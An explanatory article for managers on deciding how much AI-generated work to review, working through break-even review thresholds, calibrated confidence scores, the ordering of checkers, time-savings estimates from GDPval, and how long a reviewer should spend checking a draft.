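# How managers can decide how much AI-generated work to review

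## The review decision and the kinds of claims made about it

Reviewing AI-generated work means checking text, code, figures or analysis from an AI system before anyone relies on it. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to requests. Their mistakes are mixed in with a lot of correct work, so someone has to decide which work to read closely.

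Managers often receive more AI-generated work than their staff can carefully review. At a hypothetical financial advisory firm, an AI system drafts 500 client summaries a week from meeting notes and account records and sends them to a manager's team. Checking one carefully against the records takes 12 minutes. The team can spare 20 hours a week for this, enough to check 100 summaries. The other 400 go out unread or after only a glance.

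### Four choices that are easy to run together

Whether to check a summary depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake in it would do. To decide which summaries to check, a manager needs a way to tell risky ones from safe ones. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI tools in regulated firms, describes the extreme case, in which a tool gives no signal of its confidence and a reviewer therefore has no basis for leaving anything unchecked.

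How long to spend checking a summary is a separate question. A two-minute check will catch a misspelt name, and a twelve-minute check might catch a return that belongs to the wrong quarter. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each get the same AI-drafted page of company figures. One checks it against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong numbers and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft because it looks good and finishes in six. The second analyst is much faster, but the two wrong numbers are still on the page and someone will come across them later.

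She also has to decide how many summaries to sample, which is more about learning how often the system errs than about catching individual errors. If she picks 100 at random, she can use the share of faulty ones to estimate the error rate across all 500. If she picks the 100 that look riskiest, she'll probably catch more errors but learn little about the other 400. Both kinds of review have to fit in the same 20 hours.

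Finally, managers have to decide who or what does the checking. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which deals with AI-written study materials at a university, says that institutional policy rarely mentions this choice, and favours a named tutor over leaving the job to students. The Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, in *The Verification Shift* (2026), similarly wants experienced staff to check the outputs where errors would do the most harm. Software can sometimes do the checking. Fahn and Li, in an essay on AI and organisations, give the example of Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and add that strategy papers and policy analysis have nothing comparable. Client summaries fall in between, because software can compare a balance with the account record but will struggle to notice that the summary left out what the client was worried about.

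A manager who doesn't make these choices deliberately makes them by default. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI output where errors are expensive, argues that when reviewers can't keep up with the work, they continue approving items and reporting the usual throughput after they have stopped really reviewing. At the advisory firm, all 500 summaries would then be initialed, whether or not anyone had read them properly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the related point that the amount of code that needs human approval doesn't show how closely anyone read it.

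### The vocabulary, with numbers

An *item* is one piece of work that someone can accept, check or reject on its own. In this example, each summary is an item. The *error rate*, p, is the probability that an item, before anyone reviews it, contains an error that matters, such as a wrong balance. Clumsy sentences don't count. If p is 5%, about 25 of the week's 500 summaries are faulty.

If the staff read 100 summaries at random, about five will be faulty. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of faulty items that review catches. At 80%, the staff catch four of the five. An *escaped error* is one still in the work when someone uses it. This firm has 21 a week, one that a reader missed and 20 in summaries that nobody read. Perfect readers would prevent only one of these, but choosing better which 100 summaries to read could prevent many more.

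Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, a *false alarm*, by marking a sound item as faulty. Since 95 of the 100 summaries are sound, a reviewer who wrongly flags one sound summary in twenty will raise about five false alarms a week, compared with four real catches. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who work for a company that builds a fact-checking tool, warn in *GauntletScore* that false alarms waste an expert's time and teach people to ignore the checker. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer can see a fault (sensitivity) and how readily they report one (criterion).

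The remaining terms are costs, measured here in minutes. The *review cost*, c, is the time it takes to check one item, plus any delay to other work. Here it is 12 minutes, if nothing else is waiting. The *repair cost*, R, is the time it takes to fix an error that review has caught, say 20 minutes. The *loss*, L, is the harm from an escaped error, whoever bears it. For example, a client calls, an adviser finds the records, and someone writes a correction and an apology, for a loss of, say, 300 minutes. The loss is usually the hardest of the numbers to estimate, partly because the person who bears it is often not the person who did the checking. Lijo doesn't try to measure it. He works out how large the loss from an error would have to be for an AI tool to stop being worth using, and leaves managers to compare that with their own.

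*Expected loss* is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, which gives the average loss per item over many items. If an unread summary has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that wastes 300 minutes, its expected loss is 15 minutes. Most such summaries waste no time, and a few waste the full 300 minutes.

A check takes 12 minutes, which is less than 15, but this doesn't settle whether checking is worthwhile, because the check misses one error in five and the errors it catches still need repair. A break-even formula that accounts for both gives a *review threshold*, the error probability above which checking an item is expected to take less total time than accepting it unchecked.

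The 5% is also an average, and some summaries are surely riskier than others. If the AI system gives each summary a probability of error, she can sort by it, provided that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the summaries given a 10% chance of error turn out to be wrong. She can't check calibration or learn d from her reviewers' own records, since those list only the errors they caught. She needs a *blind audit*, an independent check of finished work by someone who doesn't know how it was produced or reviewed.

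### What AI changes about an old problem

Manufacturers have long faced a similar decision about how much to inspect. In acceptance sampling, which became common during the Second World War, an inspector draws a random sample from a production lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defective pieces in the sample. The method suits goods that would take too long or cost too much to inspect one by one, or that testing destroys. A batch of five hundred summaries resembles a production lot, but it lacks some of the conditions that let manufacturers rely on sampling.

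AI can produce drafts faster and in greater numbers than people can. When a person needed an hour to write each summary, that time limited how many a reviewer received. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical model, treats checking as an expense with its own budget, and MIT Sloan's account of the work concludes that AI has made work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) compares software companies that buy AI licences before they budget for checking to a factory that adds machines upstream but no inspectors, so the queue moves to inspection.

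Managers can also no longer infer much from polish. A rushed human summary tended to look rushed, and Fahn and Li write that length and coherence were imperfect but informative signs of effort. An AI draft looks careful whether or not it's right. Hobbs and Hinson report that they sent an AI-drafted message unchecked. It read naturally, but it credited a lawyer with an appeal he had written about but never argued.

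Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that complex prose was associated with better odds of publication in papers without signs of AI writing, and with worse odds in papers that had them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that well-tailored job applications on Freelancer.com predicted successful work before language models spread, but not afterwards. Neither study concerns mistakes in business documents, so applying the findings to the review of those documents is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, goes further and argues that academic reviewers should mostly disregard the quality of the writing.

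The error rate varies a great deal with the task. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, scores models separately on answering questions about images, from memory, with the help of search, and relying only on a supplied document. The last is closest to the client summaries. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures hallucinations, meaning claims that the source doesn't support, in summaries of a supplied document. The newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on it in October 2026.

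It would be a mistake to use such a figure as p. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of hard knowledge questions, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Those add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total, and "hallucination rate" evidently means different things on different leaderboards. Accuracy can't be used to work out p either, because it doesn't separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. *Why language models hallucinate* compares two older OpenAI models that answered 22% and 24% of a set of questions correctly. The first got 26% wrong and the second 75%, because the first declined to answer about half the time. None of these tests measures whether an error would have mattered to a client.

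The rate also changes when the software changes. On the Vectara leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a higher hallucination rate (12.1%) than its older Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0%). *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that even an update that raises average accuracy can introduce errors on items the older version got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that moving from version 2.5 to version 3.0 of the Qwen model lost 22.6% of the older version's correct judgements about whether documents were relevant. Providers sometimes make such changes without warning, and according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), nobody notices until users complain. The manager may therefore not know whether the 5% she measured in spring still applies.

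### Derived, borrowed and measured claims

Advice about how much to review rests on very different kinds of work, which support very different conclusions.

| Kind of work | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | What must be true wherever its assumptions hold | Whether they hold for a real team |
| Simulation | How a model behaves, and whether its algebra is right | Anything about what the model leaves out |
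| Theoretical synthesis (combines existing theories and findings, with no new data) | Which known results bear on a question, and what advice is worth testing | Whether the advice works |
| Controlled experiment | That one change caused a difference, for the reviewers and tasks in the test | That other reviewers, tasks or models would show the same difference |
| Observation of deployed work | What happened to real items under real deadlines | Why it happened, or how many errors nobody found |
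| Survey | What people remember, believe or say they do | How often errors occur |
| Case report | That a failure can happen, and how it unfolded | How common it is |

Surveys are perhaps the easiest to misread. "Workslop" is a recent name for AI output that looks finished but has little in it. Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,150 American employees could recall receiving some that affected their work. This figure isn't an error rate, because someone who remembers a single bad memo counts the same as someone who gets them daily. Case reports, by contrast, give precise details about a single event. Fahn and Li recount that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited papers that don't exist. The case shows that a large firm can let such errors through, but not how many of its reports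 contain them.

Observational studies give real counts but leave the causes uncertain. Kusumegi and colleagues studied about two million papers and still write that they cannot identify cause and effect, because researchers chose for themselves whether to use AI.

Claims about review also differ in where they come from. A claim is *derived* if it follows from assumptions, *borrowed* if it comes from research on something else, and *measured* if it comes from people or machines actually reviewing AI output. Lijo's paper contains all three and is unusually open about which is which. His rule for how long to check is derived. One of its assumptions, about how quickly a searcher finds a fault, is borrowed from a 1946 US Navy report on search. His simulations confirm the algebra, but he writes, "They do not verify the world." His measurements come from an experiment in which one AI model checked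 another's drafts, which he says is not direct evidence about people. A manager who applies the rule to human reviewers is therefore using it without a direct test on people from this paper.

Claims in the same paper sometimes need different labels. Galdin and Silbert observed that tailored applications lost their predictive value, but their estimate that the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often comes from simulating a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability.

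Borrowed claims can still be right. Fahn and Li cite evidence from algorithm-assisted evaluation that people look less carefully once an algorithm has made the first check, and the same could easily happen at the advisory firm. With 500 summaries a week, the manager could find out by running an automatic check on a random half of the summaries her staff read, telling the readers which half, and having someone audit both halves blind.

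## When a check costs less than the errors it prevents

Whether the advisory firm's 12-minute checks are worthwhile depends on the break-even formula, which takes only a few steps to derive.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write price quotes. Checking a quote costs $20 (c), and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones (d). A wrong quote that reaches a customer costs $1,000 (L), while correcting one before it goes out costs $50 (R).

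If the company sends a quote unchecked, its expected loss is pL. At an error rate of 10%, that's $100.

If it checks the quote, it pays the $20 whatever happens. It also pays for a repair if the quote is faulty and the reviewer notices, which has probability pd, and it bears the full loss if the quote is faulty and the reviewer doesn't notice, which has probability p(1 − d). The expected total is

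c + pdR + p(1 − d)L

At a 10% error rate this comes to $20 + $3.50 + $30 = $53.50, so checking is well worth it. In general, a check pays when the total is less than pL, and collecting the terms leaves

p · d · (L − R) > c

The left side is the chance that the check catches an error, multiplied by what the company saves when it does. The saving is $950 rather than $1,000 because a caught error still costs $50 to repair. Solving for the error rate gives the review threshold, c / (d(L − R)), which is 20 / (0.7 × 950), or 3.0%.

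Reviewers also flag some correct quotes. If they flag 5% of them, and each false alarm wastes $100 of someone's time, checking a correct quote costs an extra $5 on average. If f is the false-alarm rate and F is the cost of each false alarm, the threshold becomes (c + fF) / (d(L − R) + fF), which is 25 / 670, or 3.7%. OpenAI weighs false alarms similarly for its automatic code reviewer.

| What the company counts | Review threshold |
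|---|---|
| Only the cost of the check and the loss | 2.0% |
| Reviewers miss 30% of faulty quotes | 2.9% |
| Each caught error costs $50 to repair | 3.0% |
| Reviewers flag 5% of sound quotes, at $100 each | 3.7% |

Missed errors and false alarms matter much more here than repairs do. A company that ignored both would check quotes with a 2.5% chance of error and lose money doing so.

For the client summaries, with d at 80%, L at 300 minutes and R at 20, the threshold is 12 / (0.8 × 280), or 5.4%. The average error rate is 5%, so if the manager can't tell which summaries are more likely to contain errors, checking takes slightly more time than it saves. The average total is 15.8 minutes per summary with checking and 15 without.

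The result changes if she can tell which summaries are more likely to contain errors. Suppose 100 of the 500 summaries have a 17% chance of error and the other 400 have a 2% chance, which still averages 5%. Checking one of the risky summaries saves a net 26 minutes on average, so using her team's 20 hours of review time on those would save about 43 hours net. Using the same 20 hours on the safer summaries would lose about 12 hours net.

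### Factory inspectors, forecasters and doctors

The statistician W. Edwards Deming included a version of this rule in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. Suppose a factory builds products from parts it buys. Inspecting one part costs k1, and taking apart and repairing a product that fails because of a bad part costs k2. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above k1/k2, and none if it's below. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming thought acceptance sampling wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get defective products.

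When production is stable, inspecting half the parts is never the best choice. Every part has the same chance of being defective, and an inspector who finds a good one learns nothing about the next, so if one part is worth inspecting, they all are. Sampling is useful when quality changes from lot to lot, because it helps the inspector judge which kind of lot has arrived. AI-generated work is closer to this second case, since tasks differ in difficulty and the software changes.

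Deming's rule also depends on a safeguard that most AI-generated work lacks. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* assumes that the company tests the final product before it leaves, and that a product with a defective part fails the test. A bad part that nobody inspected therefore leads to a repair inside the factory, and the company can easily look up what the repair cost. No such test catches a wrong balance in a client summary before the client receives it.

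Meteorologists have used a similar rule, the cost-loss model, since at least the 1950s. A town can salt its roads tonight at a cost of C, or risk a loss of L if they freeze. It should salt when the probability of ice is above C/L. This is the break-even rule when repair is perfect and free, as in the top row of the table. If the chance of ice is 10%, a town where salting costs a twentieth of the loss should salt, and a town where it costs a fifth should not. This is one reason for forecasters to publish probabilities and let people who know their own costs decide whether to act.

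In "The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making" (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a doctor who suspects a disease and can do nothing, order a test and follow its result, or treat at once. They derived a probability of disease below which the test isn't worth its risks, and a higher one above which it's better to treat without testing. Their lower threshold has the same form as the false-alarm formula above, with the risk of the test in place of c, the harm of treating a healthy patient in place of F and the benefit of treating a sick one in place of L − R. The upper threshold also has an equivalent in AI work, because some drafts are so likely to be wrong that it's better to send them back unread.

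### Why one confidence cut-off doesn't suit all work

It's tempting to set a single rule such as "a person reads anything the system is less than 95% sure about". Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, shows why this goes wrong for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The unit there is one field, such as a payment amount or a line of description. If the software is right about a field with probability q, and a share r of fields is still wrong after review, then review has the lower expected loss only when

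q < 1 − r − c/L

The right side depends on L, so each kind of field needs its own cut-off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review costs $2 and leaves 0.5% of fields wrong. A mistake costs $20 to fix in a description and $5,000 in a payment amount. The manager should send descriptions to review when confidence is below 89.5%, and payment amounts when it's below about 99.5%. A field whose errors cost $2 or less never needs review.

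A 95% confidence cut-off leads to two mistakes here. It sends a description with 92% confidence to a reviewer, even though the review costs more than the $1.60 expected loss. The second, much larger mistake is letting through a payment amount with 97% confidence, where the expected loss is $150 and a review would have reduced the total to $27.

Lonkar derives this result but does not test it on data. Unlike the detection rate used so far, his r stays the same however many errors the work started with. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors leaves fewer behind when there were fewer to find. A fixed r better describes a reviewer who occasionally mistypes a correct amount, since those mistakes don't become rarer when the work has fewer errors. If r is fixed, review can make very accurate work worse.

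### A cheap check before the expensive one

Often a cheap check is also available, such as a second AI model that scores each draft. The manager can then accept or reject a draft based on its score, or pay a person to review it fully. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that if the scores are calibrated, the best policy is to accept drafts that score above one threshold, reject those that score below a second, lower threshold, and pay for full review of those in between.

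To find the thresholds, measure everything in full reviews, so that a full review costs 1. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs 20 and rejecting a right one costs 5. (Their paper writes these weights as penalties divided by how often answers are wrong or right.) If W is the probability that the answer is right, the expected costs are

- accept: 20 × (1 − W)
- reject: 5 × W
- full review: 1

Accepting the work costs less than a full review when its score, W, is above 0.95, and rejecting it costs less when W is below 0.20. A full review is worth its cost only for scores in between. If wrongly accepting work and wrongly rejecting it each cost less than two full reviews, a full review isn't worth its cost at any score.

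Calibrated scores can still be useless for choosing which drafts to review. A checker that gives every draft a score of 0.95, when 95% of the drafts are right, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. With the costs above, the expected cost per draft is then 1, whether the manager accepts them all or reviews them all. A calibrated checker that gives half the drafts 0.99 and half 0.91 has the same average score, but the manager can accept the 0.99s and review only the rest, reducing the expected cost to 0.6. Kiyani and colleagues call this separation between scores sharpness.

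The published thresholds also rest on the assumption that a full review defines the right answer and so never misses an error. If a human reviewer catches only 70% of wrong answers, a full review costs 1 plus 6 × (1 − W), because the other 30% still get through at a cost of 20 each. The higher threshold then falls slightly, from 0.95 to 0.93, but the lower one rises from 0.20 to 0.64. When a draft is probably bad and the reviewer might miss the error, it's better to throw it away. A manager who used the published thresholds with ordinary reviewers would send them many drafts that should be discarded.

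The later part of the paper drops the calibration assumption. Its algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results come in and sends a few randomly chosen drafts from the accept and reject zones to full review. Without these reviews, the initial check's mistakes in those zones would go undetected. In tests on mathematics and puzzles, the algorithm was about as reliable as full review of everything, with far fewer full reviews. Unlike puzzles, though, client summaries often have no clear right answer.

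A manager with two cheap checkers has to combine their scores, and averaging them may be wrong. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out which formula suits which situation. Suppose both checkers give a draft a 0.9 probability of being right, and the manager sends drafts at 0.9 or below to full review. Averaging gives 0.9, so the draft goes to full review. If the checkers use independent evidence and half of all drafts are right, the correct method is to multiply the odds, which gives 0.99, and the manager should accept the draft. But if 95% of all drafts are right, a score of 0.9 means the checker found evidence against the draft, and two independent scores of 0.9 lower the probability to 0.81. Two AI models with similar training may not be independent, in which case the second score adds little.

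### Which checker should come last

Checkers can also add errors. A reviewer can "correct" a figure that was right, or an AI editor can change a sentence's meaning while smoothing it. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025, *Management Science*) presents a theoretical model of a chain of checkers who can each fix existing errors and introduce new ones. It ranks checkers by their ability to correct errors relative to the number they introduce, and puts the checker with the highest ratio last.

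Suppose that 5% of drafts are faulty and that review can include two steps, an AI check and a human check. The AI fixes 80% of the faulty drafts it sees but spoils 4% of the sound ones, so the ratio of its fix rate to its spoil rate is 20. The human fixes only 60% of the faulty drafts but spoils 1% of the sound ones, which gives a ratio of 60.

| Order | Faulty after the first check | Faulty at the end |
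|---|---|---|
| AI, then human | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Human, then AI | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The AI checker is better than the human at finding errors, but it shouldn't check last, because nobody would then fix the drafts it spoils. It has many chances to spoil one, since 95% of drafts start out sound. Having the AI check last gives a worse result than the human working alone. Even if the AI checks first, the result is only slightly better than the human's alone, so the AI checker may not be worth having.

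In Zhong's model, people early in the sequence should put in less effort and focus on correcting errors, while those near the end should work harder and focus on not adding new ones. He also finds that generative AI is more likely than earlier technology to belong in the final position, though there it risks adding hallucinations that no one will catch. Whether it belongs there in a given office depends on how often each checker damages good work, which few managers know.

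### Counting review in the time that AI saves

The same arithmetic can show whether it's worth using an AI system at all. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave AI models tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare the results with an expert's work. They then estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model, reviewing its draft, and redoing the whole task if the draft wasn't good enough.

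On the 220 tasks in this comparison, an expert working alone took 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a draft took 109 minutes, and GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to write one. The graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time, and the formula treats those drafts as accepted and the other 61% as failures. The expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The speed-up is 404 / 360, or 1.12. GPT-5 wrote its drafts 90 times as fast as the expert, but reviewing and redoing them took up nearly all the time saved.

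Trying the model saves time only if the expert accepts more than 28% of the drafts (113.5 / 404). The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so using it would have made the expert slower.

These figures are from 2025, and newer models now outperform GPT-5. If the expert accepted 80% of drafts and review took the same time, the speed-up would be 2.1. Lijo points out that even if the expert accepted every draft, the 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to 3.56, unless people also got faster at reviewing.

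The 39% figure may also reflect too strict a standard, even for GPT-5. When other experts reviewed the drafts that had lost to the expert's version, they judged only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Many of the rest were usable but not as good. If a manager accepts every draft that isn't bad or catastrophic, the speed-up is roughly 2.2x.

However, the formula assumes that the reviewer misses nothing, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. They report that about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or 1.8% of all its drafts, were catastrophic, for example because the draft gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If reviewers caught 70% of these, a rate taken from the price quotes rather than GDPval, about one task in 180 would still contain a catastrophic mistake after review. The method saves 44 minutes a task, so the whole saving would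 disappear if each such mistake did harm equivalent to around 8,000 minutes of work, or a little over three working weeks. A wrong diagnosis can easily do more harm than that. But experts make catastrophic mistakes too, and the comparison doesn't count those either.

### What the numbers have to be like

The break-even rule needs values for p, the error rate, and L, the cost of an error, and managers usually have to guess at least one. The threshold for the price quotes is 3.0% if a wrong quote costs $1,000, but 6.3% if it costs $500 and 0.6% if it costs $5,000, so a bad guess about L can reverse the decision. A wrong decision costs little when the error rate is near the threshold. If a wrong quote costs $1,000, the company loses less than $7 per quote by not checking at an error rate of 4%, and about the same by checking at 2%. A better estimate is worth the time only when the plausible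 range extends far from the threshold on both sides. Managers can estimate p from samples of finished work, but the samples won't show what an error costs a client.

If the company uses a score instead of an average to decide what to review, the score has to be calibrated for the item under review. Lonkar warns that high confidence in each piece of text doesn't carry over to the whole document. A page with 20 fields, each 99% likely to be right, has an 18% chance of containing at least one error if the errors are independent. A manager who took 99% as the chance that the whole page was right would leave it unchecked, and the missed errors could be expensive.

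The rule also adds up losses one item at a time, so ten wrong quotes count as ten times the cost of one. Sometimes they cost less, because they all went to the same customer and one phone call settles them. They can also cost far more. If the AI system uses last year's tax rate in every quote, the company faces public embarrassment and perhaps action by a regulator. Checking any one of those quotes would have been worth much more than the rule suggests, because it could have led someone to stop the others.

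The rule assumes that the detection rate, d, is 70% whether errors are common or rare, but this may not be true. Lijo mentions the low-prevalence effect, a finding from research on visual search that people miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it seldom appears. If the same thing happens to people who review AI drafts, they would catch a smaller share of errors as the AI system improved. If d fell from 70% to 35%, the threshold for price quotes would double to 6.0%, and checking quotes at a 4% error rate would cost more than the errors it prevented. The length of the check and the reviewer's other work also affect d.

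### Rare, very large losses

Frequent minor errors and rare disastrous ones can have the same expected loss. If 5% of a company's AI-written documents contain an error that costs $1,000, the expected loss is $50 per document. It is also $50 per document at a company where one document in 20,000 contains an error that costs $1 million. If each company uses 10,000 of these documents a year, each has an expected loss of $500,000 a year.

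The first company will have about 500 errors a year, and its losses will almost always be within $50,000 of the average. The second has a 61% chance of losing nothing in a given year and a 39% chance of losing at least $1 million, so it never loses the average amount of $500,000. If it can't survive a $1 million loss, the average is no help, because the company would go out of business before later good years could offset the bad one. It could reasonably pay much more than $50 per document to remove the risk, for the same reason that people buy house insurance even though the premium exceeds the average claim.

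The average is also hard to learn from experience. The second company will probably have no losses in its records for the past year, and a manager who estimated L from those records would conclude that checking wasted money. When most of the expected loss comes from rare events, an estimate based on a short record will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. The manager has to estimate such losses from what an error could do, such as the largest payment it could misdirect.

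Average quality scores have a similar weakness. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average, a system can score higher than another while being worse at the thing that matters most. Suppose payment amounts make up 10% of a score. A system that gets every payment amount wrong and everything else right scores 90%, which beats a system that gets 85% of each kind of field right. Lonkar instead sets a separate maximum error rate for each critical kind of field, such as amounts, account numbers and plus or minus signs. A system has to meet all of these limits before its average counts. He minimises the expected cost only after applying the limits, and if no confidence cut-off keeps the errors within them, the system may not run without people.

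A manager can do the same more simply, for example by having someone check every payment above $100,000, whatever its confidence score. But reviewers will still miss some errors. If they catch 70% of the errors at the second company, the chance of a million-dollar mistake falls from one document in 20,000 to about one in 67,000, which still leaves about a one-in-seven chance of such a mistake each year. If losing $1 million would ruin the company, it also needs to make the mistake smaller, for instance by capping the amount a single document can commit it to, or by delaying payments so that someone can cancel them.

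## How long to check when reviewers are busy or do not bear the loss

The break-even rule assumes that a check takes a fixed time and catches a fixed share of faults, such as 12 minutes to catch 80% of the faulty summaries. But reviewers can stop after three minutes or continue for thirty, so a manager needs to know how much each extra minute is worth.

### Review as a search

Suppose a draft contains one error and a reviewer is comparing it with the records. If a reviewer who hasn't found the error yet is always equally likely to find it in the next minute, the chance of having found it after V minutes is

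1 − exp(−V/τ)

where τ (tau) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If τ is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. Later minutes find less because fewer errors remain.

Lijo, an independent researcher, uses this curve to work out when to stop checking. His paper is an unreviewed preprint from October 2026, and he credits the mathematics to Bernard Koopman, who wrote the 1946 Navy report on search. The derivation is short enough to check by hand, so the lack of peer review matters less than whether the assumptions suit real reviewers. Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that reviewers raise no false alarms.

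With all costs in minutes, one more minute of checking costs one minute. It finds an error only if the draft has one, the reviewer hasn't found it yet, and it turns up in that minute. Those chances are p, exp(−V/τ) and about 1/τ. Finding the error saves L − R, so the reviewer should carry on as long as

p × exp(−V/τ) × (L − R)/τ > 1

When the check begins, V is 0 and the condition becomes p > τ/(L − R). Lijo's threshold, written p† here, is therefore τ/(L − R). If p is below p†, even the first minute isn't worth spending. If p is above it, the best checking time is

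V = τ × ln(p/p†)

If τ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and L is 600, then p† is 5/590, or 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of error is worth checking for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of errors.

This changes the answer for the advisory firm, because a short check is worthwhile even though the 12-minute one isn't. A 12-minute check that catches 80% of errors implies a τ of about 7.5 minutes, which puts p† at 2.7%. The earlier threshold of 5.4% applied only to the full 12-minute check. At the firm's average error rate of 5%, the best check takes 4.7 minutes and catches just under half the errors. The average total is then 13.2 minutes per summary, compared with 15 for no check and 15.8 for the 12-minute check. The saving is small, and it would disappear if a reviewer needed two minutes to open the right records.

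### Why a better AI system may not mean fewer escaped errors

A reviewer who follows this rule stops checking when the chance that the draft has an error they haven't found falls to p†. With a better AI system, that chance starts lower, so the reviewer reaches p† sooner, but the chance of a missed error when they stop is the same. In Lijo's example, cutting the AI system's error rate from 10% to 1% saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but 0.85% of drafts go out with an error either way. That share falls only when the system's error rate drops below 0.85%, and then nobody checks its work.

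This result depends on reviewers finding errors at a steady rate. The table shows, for three initial error rates, the share of drafts that still contain an error after a check of the best length.

| How the search goes | 2% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors turn up steadily | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| The same, but the reviewer stops at the first error | 0.84% | 0.77% | 0.60% |
| Slow start, then errors turn up faster | 0.31% | 0.22% | 0.19% |
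| Some errors are obvious, others well hidden | 1.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The second row gives Lijo's own figures. He also tried the two other search curves and reports that the share of escaped errors drifts. The last two rows show the results of applying those curves to his example. On all of these curves, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors.

The last row seems the most realistic for client summaries, where a reviewer may quickly notice a wrong name but not a return from the wrong quarter. In that case, a better AI system reduces escaped errors, but by a smaller factor than it reduces errors overall. Cutting the error rate fifteenfold, from 30% to 2%, cuts escaped errors only about threefold. With a slow start, escaped errors rise as the AI system improves. Short documents can also break the rule, because a reviewer can finish checking everything, as happened with AI reviewers in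 Lijo's experiment that looked up every figure in a brief.

Making errors quicker to find helps more reliably. If the AI system puts a source link next to each figure and this halves τ to 2.5 minutes, p† falls to 0.42%. For a draft with a 10% chance of error, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the reviewer misses half as many errors. Lijo predicts this benefit but has not tested it.

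### The cost of trusting the AI system too much

Reviewers can choose the right checking time only if they know the error rate. Suppose a reviewer thinks the AI system makes errors m times less often than it really does. The reviewer then stops τ × ln m minutes too early and lets through m times as many errors. After subtracting the time saved, the average loss per draft is

τ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Suppose the true error rate is 10%, but the reviewer believes it's 1%, and the other numbers are as before. The reviewer then checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but adds 45 minutes of later losses, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

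A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold spends an extra 11.5 minutes checking each draft, but catching more errors recovers some of that time, so the net loss is 7 minutes. Underestimating the rate loses more time, because each tenfold underestimate cuts checking by the same 11.5 minutes but multiplies the missed errors by ten. The difference hardly matters for small misjudgements, because underestimating by a factor of two loses 1.5 minutes and overestimating by two loses 1.0.

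The formula for over-trust applies only if the reviewer still does some checking. If the true error rate is 5% and the reviewer thinks it's 0.5%, they don't check at all, and the loss is 15.6 minutes.

Over-trust is hard for a manager to notice, because in time records the over-trusting reviewer looks 12 minutes faster per draft. Lijo proves that, whatever the search curve, a reviewer who trusts the AI system more never spends longer checking and always misses at least as many errors. So when the error rate is uncertain, it makes sense to assume a high one, and a manager needs many clean audits before she can justify skipping review.

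### When other work is waiting

Reviewing each of the 500 client summaries for the optimal 4.7 minutes would take 39 hours a week, but the advisory firm's team has only 20. Each minute spent on one summary is therefore taken from another, so it should be given more weight than if the team had time to spare.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out how much more. They write θ (theta) for the cost of keeping a reviewer busy for one unit of time, and derive a threshold of θ/(κK). Their κ is how fast review removes risk, which is 1/τ in the symbols used here, and their K is the loss L. The threshold is therefore

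θτ/L

Lijo's threshold is τ/(L − R), so the two agree when a minute costs one unit and repair is free.

With free repair, a τ of 5 minutes and a loss of 600, the threshold is 0.83%. If the queue makes each reviewer minute count as three, the threshold rises to 2.5%. The best checking time for a draft with a 10% chance of error then falls from 12.4 minutes to 6.9, and reviewers miss three times as many errors in the drafts they check.

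In this model, θ comes from the queue. Each extra minute of review delays the tasks behind it, so θ rises as the team gets closer to its limit. But when θ rises, reviewers check less, which shortens the queue and lowers θ. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the θ at which these effects balance. They count only the delay, so a manager who wants to include the reviewer's pay has to add it.

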